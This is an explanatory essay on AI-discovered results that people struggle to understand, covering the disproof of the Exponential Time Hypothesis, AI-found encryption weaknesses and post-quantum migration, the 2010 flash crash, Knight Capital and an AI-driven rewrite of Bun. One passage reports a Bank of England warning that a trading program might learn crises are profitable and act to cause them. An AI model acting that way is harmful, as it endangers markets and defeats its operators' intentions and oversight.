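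The argument shows that some complete explanations will be too long for any one person to hold in mind, but not that any solution is incomprehensible in principle. Yampolskiy himself says that people will fail to understand some explanations "in practice", even if "theoretically, given infinite time", people belong to the same class of computing machine as a superintelligence.

### Deutsch's reply

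In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch claims that people can understand anything that can be explained. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies, in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, that if brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He thinks brains lack no other kind of capacity because they are universal, like computers. A universal machine can carry out any computation that another machine can, given enough time and memory.

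A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that a young child could learn to carry out every basic operation of logic, and in that sense perform any computation, without knowing why they were doing any of it. This seems right on this point, because using a computer for extra memory doesn't give a person understanding. Deutsch could answer that the child will grow up and learn. That is a good reason to doubt that there is a fixed barrier, but it doesn't show how long the learning would take.

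Deutsch's claim also covers only what can be explained. Some true statements may have no explanation much shorter than the calculation that establishes them. In those cases, machines would have no deeper insight than people and Deutsch would still be right, but people would have to rely on the answer without knowing why it is true.

The most plausible view lies between these two. People could probably understand most solutions with enough time and help, but they may not have the time. For example, someone who read one line of the Riemann proof every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need sixteen years to read the original Lean files and less than a month to read the shortened version. If the shortest good explanation of another result took two hundred years to learn, no individual would live long enough to understand it, even if nothing in it was beyond a human mind.

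### Can understanding keep up?

Chess players had plenty of time to learn from AlphaZero. The program appeared in 2017, and the journal version of the study in which grandmasters were taught its ideas came out in 2025. The rules of chess did not change in the meantime. Researchers facing a steady flow of new results, as mathematicians did in autumn 2026, may not have as much time.

As a hypothetical example, suppose AI systems produce 60 important results a month and specialists can work through 20. The backlog grows by 40 results a month and reaches 480 after a year. If specialists take the results in order, they will reach the newest one in 480/20 = 24 months. After another year, the wait will be four years.

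| Invented case | Arrive per month | Digested per month | Backlog after a year | Wait for the newest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 20 | 480 | 24 months |
| Twice as many specialists | 60 | 40 | 240 | 6 months |
| Better AI doubles both rates | 120 | 40 | 960 | 24 months |

Every result in this example is understandable, and people understand more of them each month, but at the starting rates the share they understand never rises above a third. Hiring more specialists shortens the wait a lot, but the backlog still grows. AI systems that explain well could help more, but if the same progress also speeds up discovery, the wait stays the same and the backlog doubles.

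Real results are less uniform than this. One good idea may explain fifty of them at once, and many will never need an explanation because nobody uses them. But a new result takes longer to understand if it depends on several others that people have not yet understood.

Specialists could study the most important results first, but they would have to recognise which ones are important before people start relying on them. A theorem that seems unimportant may stay far down the queue until someone builds a widely used program on it.

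## What happens when a result undermines something everyone depends on?

People often rely on a calculation being too slow for anyone to carry out. Theorists assume that certain problems have no fast solution and work out what follows. Banks assume that a thief can't compute the secret numbers that protect a payment. A faster method can undermine anything that depends on such an assumption, even if hardly anyone understands the method.

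AI systems produced two such results in late 2026. They apparently disproved a hypothesis that hundreds of research papers relied on, and they found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Researchers repaired much of the theory within weeks, mostly with small changes to their formulas. Replacing encryption takes years because it is built into equipment worldwide.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

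The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose a host is choosing which of *n* people to invite to a party. The host has a list of conditions, each with up to three options, such as "invite Ana, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl", and wants to know whether any guest list meets them all. Each person is a *variable*, which the host sets to yes or no, and each condition is a *clause*. There are 2ⁿ possible guest lists, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows.

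Computer scientists had found better methods, the best of which take roughly 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 people, that is about 400 billion steps instead of 10³⁰. Could the number being raised to the power *n* keep falling towards 1? In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that it could not. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, is that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT puzzle with *n* variables in O(2^(εn)) steps. (The O means "at most some fixed multiple of".)

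The Standard overstated ETH by describing it as the idea that computers must try nearly every possible answer, since 1.307ⁿ is already far below 2ⁿ. ETH would still be true if someone found a method that took 1.001ⁿ steps, as long as no method could lower the base past some fixed number above 1.

OpenAI announced its disproof on 26 October, and Anthropic published its own a few hours later. Both companies said that an internal model had found the key result on 16 October, and Anthropic said that its model had done so without human input, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). The two algorithms go further than they need to, because they count a puzzle's solutions, which is generally harder than finding out whether it has any. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the number of steps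 as:

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any positive ε. ETH requires some positive ε that no algorithm can get below, so it is false if either algorithm works as claimed.

OpenAI finished a Lean check of its proof on 17 October, and Anthropic also supplied Lean files. The Lean version of OpenAI's result has a slightly weaker time limit than the written paper but is still strong enough to refute ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at the Vienna University of Technology, expected the proof to survive but said people still had to check that the Lean statement matched the claim. Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted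 ETH for years.

Not all specialists treated ETH as refuted in November. Brunner and colleagues wrote that ETH "is false", while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) said that the two companies "claim to refute" it. ETH could still be true only if both algorithms were wrong and both Lean checks had missed the errors, which seems unlikely.

### An algorithm that wins only at absurd sizes

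Neither company expects anyone to run its algorithm. The fraction in the exponent shrinks so slowly that older methods are faster for any puzzle a person could write down.

If the constant hidden by the O is 1, the older methods need 1.307ⁿ steps, or about 2^(0.386n) when written as a power of 2.

| Number of variables, n | Steps with the new bound | Steps with older methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 2^(1.00n) | 2^(0.386n) |
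| 2^256 | 2^(0.50n) | 2^(0.386n) |
| 2^558 | 2^(0.386n) | 2^(0.386n) |
| 2^1024 | 2^(0.31n) | 2^(0.386n) |

At 65,536 variables, the new bound is no better than trying every answer. It overtakes the older methods at about 2^558 variables. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so nobody could store a puzzle that large.

The real hidden constants make things much worse. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that Anthropic's algorithm starts to win on general 3-SAT puzzles at about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. Majdoddin's improvements lower the estimate to 2^(8.6 billion), a number with about 2.6 billion digits. For the easier case of puzzles with as many clauses as variables, the improvements lower the threshold from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. OpenAI's algorithm has even higher thresholds.

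The thresholds are so high because of how the algorithm works. Anthropic's method turns a 3-SAT puzzle into a sum over a network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. It rewrites this sum as a combination of simpler ones, merges groups of nodes, and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra round of merging can divide the exponent by about √2, but it squares the number of nodes the network must start with. Ten rounds would divide the exponent by about 32, but if 4 nodes were enough without any merging, ten rounds would require 4^1024.

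Better constants would therefore not be enough. Majdoddin argues that no algorithm of the same general type can win on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, though a different type might. The work is a single-author preprint written with Anthropic's models. However, separate calculations by Szeider and another researcher agree with some of its figures.

According to a calculation by Szeider that Majdoddin cites, OpenAI's main algorithm tries every answer until the number of variables passes 2^(10.9 billion). This casts doubt on the claim in GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* that the new approach becomes more efficient than trial and error at about 10 million variables.

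The disproof also does not settle whether P equals NP. The new algorithms are still far too slow to prove that the two are equal, and Leslie Goldberg of Oxford said the result should not be seen as progress towards an answer.

### What happened to the papers that relied on it?

Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on ETH, according to GeekWeek. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look, NDTV reported. *WIRED* ran a headline calling decades of research "irrelevant".

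Most of these papers prove that if ETH is true, no algorithm can solve a particular problem faster than a certain limit. Such a proof remains valid if ETH is false, but it no longer shows how hard the problem is. To recover the conclusion, researchers need to replace ETH with a weaker assumption that is still plausible.

Brunner and colleagues found one from 1990. The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) is that no algorithm can solve every puzzle that is like 3-SAT but allows clauses of any length in O(2^(*L*^(1−ε))) steps for any constant ε > 0, where *L* is the length of the puzzle. The new algorithms do not violate SH because they reduce the exponent by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*. Cutting the exponent from *n* to *n*^0.99 would disprove SH, but the new algorithms' exponent, *n* log log *n* / √log *n*, is larger than *n*^0.99 for large enough *n*.

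Take the problem of deciding whether a route on a road map with no crossing roads can visit every town exactly once and return to the start. Researchers can turn a 3-SAT puzzle of size *s*, meaning its variables plus its clauses, into such a map with about *s*² towns. If someone could solve every map with *N* towns in 2^(*N*^0.4) steps, they could solve the original puzzle in about 2^(*s*^0.8) steps, which SH rules out. The same argument works for any power of *N* below 0.5. ETH gave a slightly stronger limit, which also ruled out smaller improvements, such as dividing √*N* by its logarithm.

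That small difference matters for some problems. Suppose you have a table of names with *k* rows and *k* columns, and you want to pick one person from each row so that everyone you pick knows everyone else. There are *k*^*k* ways to choose. Lokshtanov and two colleagues had shown that, under ETH, no method could do fundamentally better than trying them all. SH does not rule out a method that takes, say, 10^*k* steps. With 100 rows, that would be 10^100 steps instead of 10^200. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that Szeider has proposed keeping the old limit for this problem as a new hypothesis.

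Losing a reason to think a problem is hard does not provide a fast way to solve it. *Monotone Local Search* considers problems that require a connected solution, such as a set of towns that people can travel between without leaving the set. The natural way to turn such a problem into 3-SAT uses about *n* log *n* variables, and the extra log *n* factor more than cancels the saving from the new algorithms. These problems may still be as hard as people thought, but ETH no longer provides evidence for that.

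The day after OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientist Pasin Manurangsi posted a new version of one of his papers that used a weaker assumption. A day later, a group at the University of California, San Diego, followed with a proof that several versions of the new assumption were equivalent. Neither result required understanding why the algorithms work, because only the number of steps mattered. Brunner and colleagues have listed weaker hypotheses to fall back on if SH fails too.

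People may still need a deeper understanding to find all the consequences or develop a practical version. For example, Majdoddin noticed that the disproof also refutes a separate assumption about finding the largest number of clauses a guest list can satisfy, which neither company's paper mentions. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to find the disproof because people share the thinking that led to a solution, which he told AFP is "often more valuable than the solution itself".

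He saw no present threat to security but said that future extensions might require stronger encryption. According to Tamindir, one of Williams's first questions to OpenAI was whether the result affected encryption. OpenAI had checked and was reasonably confident that the result broke nothing. The encryption weaknesses that came to light five weeks later were much more worrying.

### What public-key encryption protects

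When you log in to your bank, your computer and the bank's computer need to exchange messages that nobody else can read. They can scramble the messages with a shared secret key, but they first have to agree on that key while someone may be listening to everything they send. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. In a typical system, each side keeps one number private and publishes another number calculated from it. Anyone can see the public number, but working back to the private one would take far too long.

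RSA, one of the oldest such systems, relies on multiplying two large primes being much easier than recovering them from the product. Others rely on other problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers trust them because many people have tried and failed to find a fast solution.

Private keys can also produce *digital signatures*, which anyone can check with the matching public key. Your browser uses them to confirm that it has reached your bank, and your phone uses them to confirm that an update came from the phone's maker. If someone could work out the private keys, they might read private messages or make harmful software look official.

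A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could break RSA and other widely used cryptographic systems. *Post-quantum cryptography* is a set of encryption and signature methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted several of these methods as standards.

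### Two different discoveries

Within three days, the public learned of two sets of AI discoveries about encryption. They concern different mathematics, though many news reports covered them together.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about *lattices*, regular grids of points. Finding the grid point closest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions but seems to be very hard in hundreds, and post-quantum methods can use problems of this kind to hide a secret. An unreleased version of Claude had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards: ML-KEM, which lets computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures.

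Anthropic said that its method did not break either standard in practice, but that it was now somewhat less confident in their mathematics over the long run. Outside experts could read the papers and judge for themselves. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* summarises the views of several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body that assessed the work:

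- Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said that running the algorithm against lattice systems would take computing resources beyond anything realistic.
- Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM thought researchers might improve the attack, but that a very large gap separated it from a practical one.
- Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said that Anthropic had found no better attack on the NIST standards themselves. He thought "unstructured" lattices, which lack the repeating patterns that make some systems more efficient, looked more secure as a result.

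The second discovery became public on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive communications, said AI companies had found weaknesses affecting encryption now in use. A US official said the discovery was different from Anthropic's published work, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

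| | Anthropic's lattice papers | The undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| Made public | Four full papers on 30 November | Only their existence, from 2 December |
| Concern | Mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some encryption now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Assessed by | Independent cryptographers | The companies and the US government |
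| Danger now | No practical attack | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies |

Some reassurances apply to only one of the discoveries. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* quotes the internet company Cloudflare as saying that "this research is purely theoretical". But Cloudflare wrote that about the lattice papers on 1 December, the day before the NSA's announcement, so the quote doesn't show how serious the other weaknesses are.

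### What the public does not know

The companies have not said which encryption systems are affected, how an attack would work, or how much computing power it would need. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. The NSA referred to several AI companies without naming them, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have come forward. Nobody has said publicly whether a foreign government or criminal group has found the same weaknesses.

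Outsiders therefore have to rely on a few official statements. The companies say the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed before anyone used AI to look for them. The NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to its recommended standards. But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use.

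Both statements can be true, because a weakness might take years of further work to exploit, or might expose only a few targets, while the replacement takes so long that people should start at once. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the NSA's statement was "not business as usual". Joseph Hall of Quantum Secure Encryption, a security company, thought the government was not saying that encryption was already broken.

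Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them later if someone finds a practical way to break the encryption, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA said adversaries were already doing this.

Suppose a hospital wants patients' records to stay private for 20 years and needs 5 years to replace its encryption. Records it sends just before the replacement must stay secret until 25 years from now. If someone breaks the old encryption in 10 years, they can read any records they copied during those first 5 years, and the new encryption can't protect those copies.

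A forged signature is useful only while devices still accept the old method, so a bank that switches in time faces little risk if someone later learns to forge its old signatures. But devices in factories, power stations and satellites may stay in service for decades.

### How companies and markets reacted

Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in supporting a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own plans forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with their most critical systems due earlier. Companies rarely speed up such a large project by years without a strong reason, so this is some evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, though they might also want to show customers that they are careful.

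Cryptocurrencies are particularly exposed to doubts about digital signatures. The owner of a bitcoin spends it by signing a transaction with a private key, so anyone who could forge that signature could spend the owner's money. Bitcoin and Ethereum both rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Coin Insider reports that Fireblocks, a digital-asset technology company, has released a quantum-resistant format for Bitcoin transactions, but only as unaudited research code.

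In their statement, the companies do not tell investors whether the new weaknesses affect cryptocurrencies. If a cryptocurrency needed new signatures, its users would have to agree on a change to the shared software, and many owners would then have to move their coins to new addresses. Nobody can order every bitcoin owner to upgrade, as a bank can order its staff to, and some owners could not move their coins because they have lost their keys.

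### Why can't everyone just install an update?

The flaws found in October 2026 in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, were much easier to repair. A patch could correct the faulty code, so website operators could keep their websites in PHP. They still had to install the patch, and those who were slow to do so remained at risk.

When the mathematics behind a method is weak, correcting a line or two of code won't help, because the code may already be working exactly as intended. Engineers have to replace the method, and the computers at both ends of a connection have to support the new one.

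First, an organisation has to find out where it uses the old method. A large company might have it in its website, staff badges, payment terminals, backups, printers and software from hundreds of suppliers, some of which no longer exist. The NSA wants operators of national security systems to list their public-key algorithms, their digital signatures and how their devices check firmware, the basic software built into them. Operators should isolate and monitor equipment that they can't fix immediately.

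Hardware is often the hardest part to change. When a device starts up, a component called the root of trust checks that the firmware carries a valid signature. Manufacturers may fix the public key and checking method permanently in the chip so that an intruder can't alter them, but then the owner can't replace them if the signature method becomes unsafe. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that organisations that buy equipment without quantum-resistant protection may later have to replace the hardware.

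Even devices that accept updates may lack the capacity for the new methods. A common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes. The difference would hardly matter on a laptop, but a cheap sensor with little memory and a slow radio link might not be able to handle the larger signatures.

Websites also depend on *certificates*, files that connect a site's name to its public key. Certificate authorities sign these files, and browsers come with a list of authorities to trust. Changing the signature method requires authorities to create new keys, browser makers to accept them, and websites to obtain new certificates. Older devices may not be able to check the new signatures, so many sites will want to support both methods for a while. But any device that still accepts the old signatures remains vulnerable to forged ones.

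Replacing a widely used encryption method can take decades. The complete move from Triple DES to AES, two methods that use a shared secret key, took 23 years, according to NIST, as cited in a press release from Qryptonic (2025). NIST expects the post-quantum transition to be "much larger in scale", because every public-key algorithm has to be replaced. Qryptonic sells help with post-quantum migration, so it benefits if customers worry about this, but both claims come from NIST.

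NIST published the first of its main post-quantum standards in 2024. If the transition to them took 23 years, it would finish in 2047. The US government is allowing much less time. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, only 30 days after the NSA's advisory. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already given federal agencies until 2030, rather than 2035, to complete the transition.

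A 2030 deadline may still be realistic for much of the government, since officials can set priorities and pay for new equipment. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which manages digital certificates, warned that critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources might struggle to move fast enough.

### How much of this was foreseeable?

Cryptographers did not foresee that AI systems would find these weaknesses in 2026, but they had spent years preparing to replace the same kinds of encryption. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly. NIST asked researchers for replacements in 2016, and other researchers spent years trying to break the candidates before NIST chose its standards.

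The shock would have been much worse without this work. If OpenAI and Anthropic had found the weaknesses in 2015, the government could have told people to hurry but would have had no finished standards to give them. By December 2026, 73% of human traffic to Cloudflare's network already had post-quantum protection. That figure covers one company's network and doesn't measure protection in factory controllers or military radios, but it shows that parts of the internet can change quickly when a few large companies supply most of the software.

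Luck also helped. NIST chose the replacement standards to resist quantum computers, and they happened not to have the newly discovered flaws because they rely on different mathematics. A different discovery might have weakened the replacements instead.

The timing was harder to foresee than the need for new encryption. People can follow the progress of quantum computers because companies have to build bigger machines and usually announce them. That is partly why governments could set deadlines of 2030 or 2035. A mathematical discovery may come without warning. There had been some signs, though. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model developed an attack on a simplified version of AES.

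The lattice papers show why organisations that switch to the new standards should also be prepared to replace them. Several experts recommended *crypto-agility*, the ability to change a system's encryption method without rebuilding the system. An agile payment terminal would have spare memory and a secure way to install a new algorithm, so its owner could respond to an unexpected discovery.

Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT also suggested hybrid systems, which combine several methods. For example, two computers could agree on one secret using an older method and another using ML-KEM, then combine the two secrets to make their key. If they do this properly, an eavesdropper would have to break both methods to read the messages. Hybrids are somewhat slower and more complex, but they protect against a mistake about either method.

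Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, warned against delaying the transition in response to the lattice papers. Organisations that delayed would remain on older systems such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources.

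## Why would the wider effects be hard to foresee?

When Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, nobody was planning to use one at a supermarket checkout or in eye surgery. Physicists understood the device well but couldn't predict its effects, because those depended on what other people would later build, buy and stop using. Any powerful technology can surprise people in this way, and several kinds of surprise get worse when people don't understand how the technology works.

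### Assumptions nobody has listed

Most of the assumptions behind an economy are not written down. By contrast, papers that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis usually said so, so researchers could find them once it was disproved. Cryptographers also knew which calculations their systems needed to be slow.

For example, a processor saves time by guessing which instructions it will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. Chip designers assumed that discarded work left nothing useful behind. In January 2018 researchers published an attack called Spectre, which uses traces of that work to read other programs' secrets. Almost every modern computer and phone was vulnerable.

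The researchers could explain how Spectre worked, so others knew where to look and found related attacks over the following years. If an AI system had supplied a working attack that nobody could explain, engineers could have confirmed it on the chips they tested, but they would have known less about which other designs were at risk.

Small risks of this kind add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy depends on 50 independent technical assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being overturned in a given year. The chance that none is overturned that year is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one is overturned is about 39%. If each assumption had a 5% chance of being overturned, the chance of losing at least one would be about 92%.

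| Invented case | At least one falls in a year | At least two fall in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 independent assumptions, 1% each | 39% | 9% |
| 50 independent assumptions, 5% each | 92% | 72% |
| Five groups of ten that fall together, 1% per group | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, one method overturns ten assumptions at once. Bad years are rarer than in the first row but much worse, and the same specialists may have to repair everything.

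Listing the assumptions helps only partly. If people had identified 40 of the 50 assumptions, and each had a 5% chance of failing in a given year, there would still be a 40% chance each year that at least one of the other ten would fail. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has counted the real assumptions or measured how often they fail.

### Methods that spread to other fields

In 1917 Johann Radon, working in pure mathematics, showed how to reconstruct an object from measurements along every line through it. More than fifty years later, doctors began using CT scanners, which rely on the same idea. Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, had worked out the mathematics independently.

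Someone who understands why a method works can often see which other problems it might solve. If nobody understands it, people have to try it on one problem after another. That used to be slow, which gave other fields some protection. But an AI system can try a method on thousands of problems in a few days, so such a method might spread quickly to fields that nobody could have predicted.

Opacity could also stop a method from spreading beyond its original use. A circuit like Thompson's, which depended on quirks of one chip, is of little use elsewhere. General methods are the most likely to cause trouble, and people may not know which methods are general until they are used in a new setting.

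### People change what they do

In the early 1980s, researchers in Munich compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. The brakes worked, but the two groups had similar numbers of accidents, apparently because drivers with the better brakes took more risks.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past behaviour may disappear when a government bases a policy on it, because people respond to the policy. An economist who knows which pattern a policy relies on can at least watch for the change.

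People who don't understand why a plan works don't know which changes to watch for. Suppose an AI system gives an electricity company a price schedule that reduces the evening peak in demand. It works because most families can delay their laundry by a few hours, but the company doesn't know this. Over the next few years, households buy batteries and set them to charge when electricity is cheapest, which creates a new peak at two in the morning. Engineers who understood the original plan might have foreseen this when battery sales rose, but the company only finds out when its transformers overheat.

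### Many users fail together

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and broadcasters had trouble on the same day, although each had made a reasonable choice of software.

Buyers can reduce this risk by choosing different suppliers, but only if the products also differ. Two opaque trading programs from different companies might have learned the same pattern from the same data. Neither company could discover this by reading its program, so they may not find out until both programs sell at the same time.

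Financial authorities have begun to worry about this. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis, making it worse. It also said that a trading program might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, without anyone at the firm intending it. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from major economies, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI. In January 2026, a UK parliamentary committee called for stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock.

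These warnings are about what might happen, not about a crash that an opaque model has already caused. But older and simpler trading programs have caused serious trouble.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are almost inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a *tightly coupled* system react to one another so fast that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Financial markets are a good place to study tight coupling because computers record the time of every trade.

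On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss. The crash began with E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the official report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). (The SEC regulates US share trading, and the CFTC regulates futures.) It gives this sequence:

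| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | With markets already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-speed trading firms that had bought some of the contracts started selling them, and the price fell by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These firms traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and the price fell another 1.7% |
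| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price soon began to recover |
| By 3:00 | Most individual shares had returned to normal after some had traded for a penny and others for $100,000 |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. When high-speed firms passed the same contracts back and forth, trading volume rose, so the program sold faster even though there were few new buyers. It sold 75,000 contracts in about twenty minutes, whereas the fund had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number using a mixture of people and programs.

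The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved too far. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but when many paused together, hardly anyone was left to buy. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes interviews in which traders told the SEC they had pulled back because they did not know what was going on. Some could not tell whether prices were really falling that fast or their data was wrong. At one point shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% and nobody would put up even $25 million to buy them at that price, and a minute later they were down 36%.

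No person could have worked this out in time to intervene. The SEC's staff needed three months to assemble the data on share trading, and teams of twenty or more people interviewed the firms involved. The 2010 report still did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. In 2015 US authorities charged him with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said that he had contributed to the crash.

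### Knight Capital

Two years later, a mistake at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, caused its damage in 45 minutes. In late July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the company's eight order-routing servers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The eighth server still held a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

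When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started sending orders with no way to detect when it should stop. It had received only 212 customer orders, but Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss nearly bankrupted Knight.

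One of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because those servers started running Power Peg too.

### What the safeguards can do

Regulators brought in several protections after the flash crash:

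- From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a major stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 regulators began replacing these pauses with limits that block trades too far from the recent price.
- The SEC banned the placeholder quotes that had let shares trade for a penny or $100,000.
- A rule adopted in November 2010 required brokers to have automatic controls on mistaken orders and on the total amount they could risk.
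- The SEC proposed a single record of all share orders, so that investigators could reconstruct a crash faster. Firms began reporting to it only in 2020.

The rule for brokers was already in force when Knight failed. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

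Safeguards can also have side effects. On the morning of 24 August 2015, the new price limits halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds. Traders then struggled to price funds that held halted shares.

Still, people can stop a fault without understanding it. The five-second pause in E-Mini trading worked although nobody yet knew why the price was falling. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to come back. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to an automatic stop, it would have lost far less, whatever the cause. But a pause only helps if the system can safely stop, and a power grid can't, because it has to match supply and demand all the time.

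People could understand the programs in both cases. The fund's selling rule fits in a sentence, and Knight's engineers could read their own code. The cases show how fast simple programs can cause harm when nobody has checked how they interact. Opaque programs would make recovery harder. After the flash crash, investigators learned a lot by asking firms why their programs had stopped trading. A firm using an opaque program could report what the program did but not why, and would have less reason to believe it was safe to restart.

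### Who still reads the code?

Someone who has read a program closely can sometimes prevent a surprise by noticing that a change elsewhere will break it. AI is making such close reading of software rarer.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the largest examples. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. About 64 copies of Claude finished in eleven days, at a cost of around $165,000. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account is not independent.

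Each piece of code had one AI author and at least two AI reviewers. The reviewers saw the changes without the author's reasoning, and Sumner told them to look for reasons the code was wrong. He watched the process, read a lot of the code and compared it with the original. He did not merge the new version until it passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on each operating system.

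The finished change added about a million lines. Reading it once at an illustrative rate of 400 lines an hour would take more than a year of full-time work. Anthropic started shipping the new version inside Claude Code, its programming tool, about a month after the merge. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) searched the files of his own installation and confirmed that the new version was there.

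The translation introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, necessary code was inside a check that Rust removes from the released version, so the program worked when developers tested it in debug mode but failed for some users. But the new version also fixes 128 older bugs, and Sumner says that his team finds the code familiar because it closely follows the original. Bun is a favourable case because it had a thorough set of tests and an original that people already understood, both of which a newly invented program would lack.

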